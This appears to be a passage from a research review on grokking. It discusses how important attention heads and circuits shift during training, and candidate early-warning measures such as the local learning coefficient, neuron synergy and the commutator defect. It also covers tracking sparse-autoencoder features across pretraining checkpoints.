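The important parts also changed in a much larger network. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, trained a 48-layer transformer on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 97. To find which attention heads mattered, they copied a head's output from one problem into another and measured how far the logits moved toward the first problem's answer.

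At step 1,000, when the network was memorizing, heads with a large effect were scattered across all layers. By step 100,000, they were concentrated in the first 16 and last 16 layers. Bypassing the heads in a middle layer then had almost no effect on accuracy, while bypassing those in an early or late layer made accuracy collapse. A researcher who had listed the important heads at step 1,000 would have included many in the middle layers that the finished network hardly used.

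This comparison covers only four points in training, so it does not show how quickly such a list would have become outdated. It also does not show what the early heads were doing. Early findings should hold for longer where grokking only brings more facts into an existing path, as He and colleagues argue it does for two-hop questions.

### Could researchers detect the change in time?

Restricted and excluded loss cannot warn of a coming transition, because calculating them requires knowing which frequencies the finished network uses. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when a transition will happen, and say that larger models will probably need measures not tied to one task. Researchers have since proposed several measures that require no knowledge of the final circuit.

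Some of these measures track how complex the network's solution is. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), complexity typically falls when a network groks. One would expect this if a compact rule replaces many stored answers.

The local learning coefficient, written λ, measures complexity by how precisely the weights have to be set. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, and apart from a logarithmic factor,

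V(ε) ∝ ε^λ.

Suppose a model has two weights and its loss rises like a bowl around the best setting. The volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum then becomes ten times smaller when ε does, so λ is 1. If one of the weights has no effect on the loss, the volume shrinks only by a factor of about 3.2, and λ is ½. A lower λ means that more weight settings work nearly as well. Researchers estimate λ by randomly sampling weight settings around the current ones, which requires only the training data.

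Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, found that the coefficient clearly distinguishes trained networks that learned a rule from those that memorized. It was about 8p in networks that had learned modular addition. In networks trained on random answers, it was, apart from a constant, close to 0.8p², the number of examples they had to memorize. At p = 23, these formulas give 184 and 423. The complexity of memorizing thus grew with the number of examples, as the efficiency theory assumes.

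The coefficient was harder to interpret during training. Panickssery and Vaintrob report that their estimates closely tracked the test loss, but the method is meant for networks that have settled at a minimum. Before that, the estimates depend more on the sampling settings. A commenter on the post could not tell from the curve when the network began to generalize, and suggested that the fall in training loss might explain why the coefficient rose.

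The case is stronger in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026), which averages 100 runs of a network with 1,024 squaring neurons, trained on addition modulo 53. The coefficient peaked before the network generalized, then fell as accuracy on unseen pairs rose, while training accuracy hardly changed. A simpler measure, the average curvature of the training loss, also peaked before generalization, so it might be enough for an early warning. With either measure, a researcher can recognize the peak only after the value has started to fall, which shortens the warning.

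The formulas that Cullen and colleagues derived do not by themselves explain the fall. For this network, the formula for memorization gives a coefficient of at most about 27,000. The formula for a generalizing solution that fully uses all 1,024 neurons gives about 81,000, partly because the memorization formula treats the hidden weights as fixed. The generalizing solution would have the lower coefficient only if the network effectively used no more than about a third of its neurons.

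The two studies also disagree about how network size affects the coefficient. Cullen and colleagues found that its final value grew in proportion to the number of neurons, whereas Panickssery and Vaintrob found only a slight increase in larger networks. A researcher therefore could not set one alarm threshold for all networks and would have to compare each network's coefficient with its own earlier values.

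Zhang, Shen and colleagues measured the complexity of the weights themselves. They sorted the weights in each layer into four equal groups by value and divided the resulting pattern into blocks of four by four. Each distinct block then adds an estimate of its own complexity, plus the logarithm of how often it occurs:

complexity = Σ (complexity of block + log₂ number of copies).

One hundred copies of a block with a complexity of 20 count for about 27, whereas 100 different blocks of the same complexity count for 2,000. Shrinking all the weights in a layer by the same proportion leaves the groups unchanged, so weight decay does not lower the measure merely by making the weights smaller.

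This total stayed high while the network memorized, then fell sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, as the network began to generalize. The measure is therefore more useful for confirming a change than for predicting one. Complexity can also fall without memorization being replaced, as it did when the network that learned shortest paths simplified a circuit that already worked.

### Signals from groups of neurons

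Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, looked for a warning in how neurons share information. Neurons are redundant if they carry the same information, and synergistic if together they carry information that is missing from smaller groups. For n neurons Z₁ to Zₙ, the balance between the two is

Ω = (n − 2)H(Z) + Σ [H(Zⱼ) − H(Z without Zⱼ)],

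where H is entropy, the number of bits of information in a variable or group of variables. Three neurons that always show the same random bit have Ω = 1, which indicates redundancy. Now suppose that two neurons show independent random bits, and that the third is on only if the first two differ. No pair of these neurons is related, but any two determine the third, and Ω is −1, which indicates synergy.

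Clauw and colleagues trained networks of 250 neurons on addition modulo 97 and grouped the neurons into ten clusters to keep the calculation manageable. Networks that later grokked had an early peak in synergy. Networks with much stronger weight decay did not grok and had lower synergy. The researchers call this result preliminary and say that using synergy to predict grokking needs statistical tests on more kinds of models. Each setting had only five runs, and the networks that failed to grok had such strong weight decay that many other measures might also have distinguished them.

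### Signals from the order of updates

The most extensive tests of an early warning are in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026). The measure compares the effects of two small batches of training examples, A and B. Starting from the same weights, one copy of the network takes a step on A and then a step on B, and another copy takes the steps in the opposite order. The commutator defect is the distance between the two endpoints, divided by the product of the step lengths:

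defect = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ × ‖ηg_B‖).

Here θ_AB and θ_BA are the final weights, η is the step size, and g_A and g_B are the gradients at the starting point. If the loss has no curvature, the order makes no difference and the defect is zero. Xu counts a warning when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its initial level.

In earlier experiments on modular arithmetic, this warning came 600 to 1,600 steps before the network generalized. Xu then tested SCAN, which involves turning commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and a task of predicting how deeply parentheses are nested. The warning came before generalization in all 11 SCAN runs where it was detectable and in all 15 parentheses runs that grokked.

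The warning came proportionally earlier in slower runs. For SCAN, Xu fitted

lead time = 0.149 × T^1.18,

where T is the step at which the network groks. For a network that groks at step 1,700, this gives a warning about 970 steps ahead. But the formula cannot hold for very slow runs, because for T above about 39,000 it puts the warning before the start of training.

A researcher would also not know T in advance. If the warning comes at step 730, the formula predicts that the network will grok at around step 1,700, but the researcher can rely on this prediction only if they already know that the formula fits this task and architecture. Almost all of the new runs grokked, so they provide little evidence about how often the defect rises in networks that never generalize.

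Interventions suggest that the defect is connected to the process that leads to grokking. Suppressing the part of each update that was perpendicular to the network's main path through weight space delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks. Increasing the defect made networks grok about 32% sooner on SCAN and about 50% sooner on parentheses, but had no effect in modular arithmetic. Increasing it further destabilized training on SCAN. Another candidate signal, the spread of the weights' path into more directions, came before generalization in modular arithmetic and on parentheses but after it on SCAN, so it would not have given advance warning on all three tasks.

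*Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) tracks a quantity D in transformers trained on addition modulo 59, and compares those that grokked with those that did not within the allotted time. The two groups began to differ 100 to 200 epochs before the successful networks generalized. D fell below 1 at about the time of grokking, so a researcher waiting for that crossing would have had little or no warning.

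*Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) also reports a signal that changes before accuracy on unseen pairs does. The signal describes how training examples are arranged in logit space. The experiments again used small networks learning a single rule: a two-layer MLP trained on addition modulo 37 and a one-layer transformer. In a language model, a signal for the whole network might indicate changes constantly, or fail to reflect a change that affects only a few circuits.

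None of these signals shows which earlier findings are about to fail. Researchers can test that more directly by repeating the ablation behind each finding at regular intervals, which does not require knowing the final circuit. If an investigator had recorded at epoch 1,000 that removing frequency 14 did no harm, repeating the test every 500 epochs should have revealed the change during circuit formation, long before test accuracy jumped. However, the investigator would still have needed to think of testing frequency 14, and repeating every ablation on a large model would take a lot of compute.

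### Following features through pretraining

Researchers can compare a language model's features at different stages of pretraining. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to break the model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Barez and colleagues treat how such features form, consolidate and drift as a separate topic within research on how models learn.

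Counting how many features persist is difficult because sparse autoencoders, the tool used to find them, give inconsistent results. Barez and colleagues list differences between random seeds among the method's known problems. Two autoencoders trained on the same checkpoint can find different features, so a feature that seems to vanish later may still be there. Suppose 70% of features match between two checkpoints. If only 75% match when researchers analyze the same checkpoint twice, most of the apparent turnover comes from the method. If 98% match in that control, the model has probably changed a lot.

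Following individual neurons avoids this problem, since a neuron can be identified by its position in the network. Nikankin and colleagues' results for arithmetic in Pythia-6.9B suggest that most of the important rule neurons an investigator could have listed partway through training were still in use at the end. But the model could already do arithmetic well at their first checkpoint, so their comparison is more like comparing epochs 9,000 and 14,000 in modular addition than starting from epoch 1,000.

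Measures broader than individual features can indicate when to recheck earlier findings. According to Cullen and colleagues, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used the local learning coefficient to study small language models, and matched changes in its curve to new linguistic abilities and to the time when certain circuits began to form. Li and colleagues' routing measures could serve the same purpose in mixture-of-experts models. Neither kind of measure identifies which features changed, so researchers who rely on a particular feature would still have to check whether it has kept its role.
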